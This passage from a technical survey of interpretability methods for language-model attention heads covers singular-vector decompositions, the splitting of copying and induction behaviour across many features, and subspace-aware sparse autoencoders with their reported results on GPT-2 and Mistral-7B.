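Bushnaq and colleagues use two definitions of activation for their pieces. If a piece reads direction v and writes vector u, its local activation on input x is the scaled projection ‖u‖(v·x). A second network predicts the piece's causal importance, a number between 0 and 1 that shows whether the model needs the piece on that input. A piece can have a high local activation and a low causal importance if later layers cancel its effect. Even these simple pieces sometimes seemed to do two unrelated things, one when v·x was strongly positive and the other when strongly negative. The researchers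 added a training penalty to separate such cases.

### Singular vectors

Singular value decomposition splits a head's matrices without training another network. Recall that the score between an attending token d and another token s, before the softmax, is x_d·Ωx_s. The decomposition rewrites this as

λ₁(q₁·x_d)(k₁·x_s) + λ₂(q₂·x_d)(k₂·x_s) + ….

The q directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the k directions. The values λ₁, λ₂, … give the strength of each pair in descending order. Applying the same method to the OV circuit gives directions v that the head reads and directions o that it writes.

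Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, used the projection onto each q, k or v as an activation score. They had a language model describe the three strongest directions of each kind for every head in Llama 3.2-1B, then tested whether the descriptions predicted which texts would activate each direction. They scored the predictions with F1, on which random guessing would score 0.143.

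One head in layer 11 had a pair of directions described as relating to festivals on the query side (F1 of 0.96) and to holidays and seasonal events on the key side (1.00). The head attended from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and setting this pair's strength to zero disrupted that attention. A single label such as "Halloween head" would leave out another pair in the same head, which concerned places and had descriptions that scored 0.85 and 0.67.

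However, many of the directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues also acknowledge that a direction with a high F1 may not be meaningful, because random directions can also receive plausible descriptions. The ablation is better evidence, but it covers only a few cases.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) derives conditions under which singular vectors match features and confirms the resulting predictions in small artificial models, GPT-2 and Pythia. But singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other, so several features can each match a different one only if the features are nearly perpendicular too. A head with 64 dimensions also has at most 64 pairs of singular vectors, which may be too few if it handles hundreds of features.

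### Copying split into many pieces

Each SAE feature and each Low-Rank Sparse Attention head always writes in a single direction, but the output of a copying head depends on the token it copies. Luger and colleagues object that these methods split behaviors such as copying into many features, when each behavior might be easier to understand whole. The same applies to succession, in which a head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2".

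Kissane et al. found hundreds of features that each predict a particular token by induction, including one just for "board". He et al. found separate small heads that perform induction for "you", "ve", last names and abbreviations. The top examples for each feature or head are easy to describe, but none of them show the general induction rule.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to recombine related features by grouping those that use a similar mixture of heads, since these move different information along the same path. Group sizes varied smoothly, with no natural dividing line. If behaviors came in two kinds, narrow ones with a single direction and broad ones such as copying, there should have been many small groups and a few large ones. Jermyn and colleagues got the same result with an SAE trained on two layers. Luger and colleagues say it is unclear whether most attention features would fit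 in two to six dimensions or whether some need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

How finely a method splits behaviors can also depend on how many components it is given. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders more features, the number in use grew almost in proportion. With their own method, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as they increased the number available eightfold. Their training requires the output to stay the same even if some of the supposedly unneeded components are switched back on. Narrow duplicates of the same mechanism would violate this requirement, because together they would add too much to the output.

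This makes the number of pieces less arbitrary, but each piece still has only one direction, so copying may still need many of them. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero causal importance also raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

### Features with several dimensions

Some features in the residual stream may need more than one direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models the residual stream as a sum of features, each with a position in its own subspace instead of a single value. In Mistral-7B, for instance, the months form a ring in calendar order.

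A natural activation score for such a feature is the norm inside its subspace. If u₁ to u_b are perpendicular unit directions that span the subspace, the score is

√((u₁·x)² + … + (u_b·x)²).

Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 2:

| Word | Position in the plane | Projection onto (1, 0) | Norm in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| April | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| July | (−2, 0) | −2 | 2 |
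| table | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.14 |

Projection onto one direction ranks "table" above both April and July. The norm within the plane separates months from other words but gives every month the same score, so only the position in the plane shows which month it is. If a polysemantic head writes to a different subspace for each behavior, a researcher could similarly compute one norm per behavior.

Ordinary SAEs tend to cover such a circle with many features. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) show why in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Two directions are enough to reach every point in a plane, but many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the sum of their activations. To represent the point (3, 3), features along the two axes need activations of 3 each, for a total of 6. A single feature along the diagonal needs only 4.24, so adding it lowers the penalty.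 If only one feature may be active at a time, the number of features needed to cover the circle grows at least in proportion to the accuracy required.

Dalili and Mahdavi's SAE has groups of six directions and keeps the 20 groups with the largest norms. They compared it with three ordinary kinds of SAE on GPT-2, using families of words such as months, colors and countries:

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | Groups of six |
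|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting which member of a family occurs | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Share of a family's representation taken over by other features (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |
| Language model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The first comparison is fair, because each method could use up to six directions. The second favors the groups, since it compares a whole group with individual SAE features. The third is the most relevant to ranking texts, because each group was scored only by its norm. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group is harder to describe with a single phrase because it combines several related values. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each kind in a different region of its subspace. Its top examples by norm would show that the group concerns time, but not how its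 subspace separates these kinds.

The groups also affect what the model writes. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the group whose norm best separated the names of months from other words. On prompts where the next word was likely to be a month, removing that group's subspace from the residual stream lowered the probability of a month from 86.1% to 40.9%.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced the block-sparse featurizer, a similar method for image models. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested a version that selects blocks by norm, using artificial data with 128 known features, half straight lines and half curved shapes. On average, the best-matching block explained 77% of the variation in a feature, compared with 36% for a single SAE feature and 65% for SAE features grouped after training. Some shapes still split across two blocks,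 even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. When blocks with overlapping subspaces were prevented from being active together, the share of curved shapes that a single block recovered well rose from 77% to 90%.

The norm also favors larger subspaces. When Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, the three-dimensional blocks usually had the largest norms, so they were selected most often and took over most of the straight lines. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of dimensions favored one-dimensional blocks instead. This problem arises only when comparing subspaces of different sizes, so it doesn't affect ranking texts by their norm in one fixed subspace.
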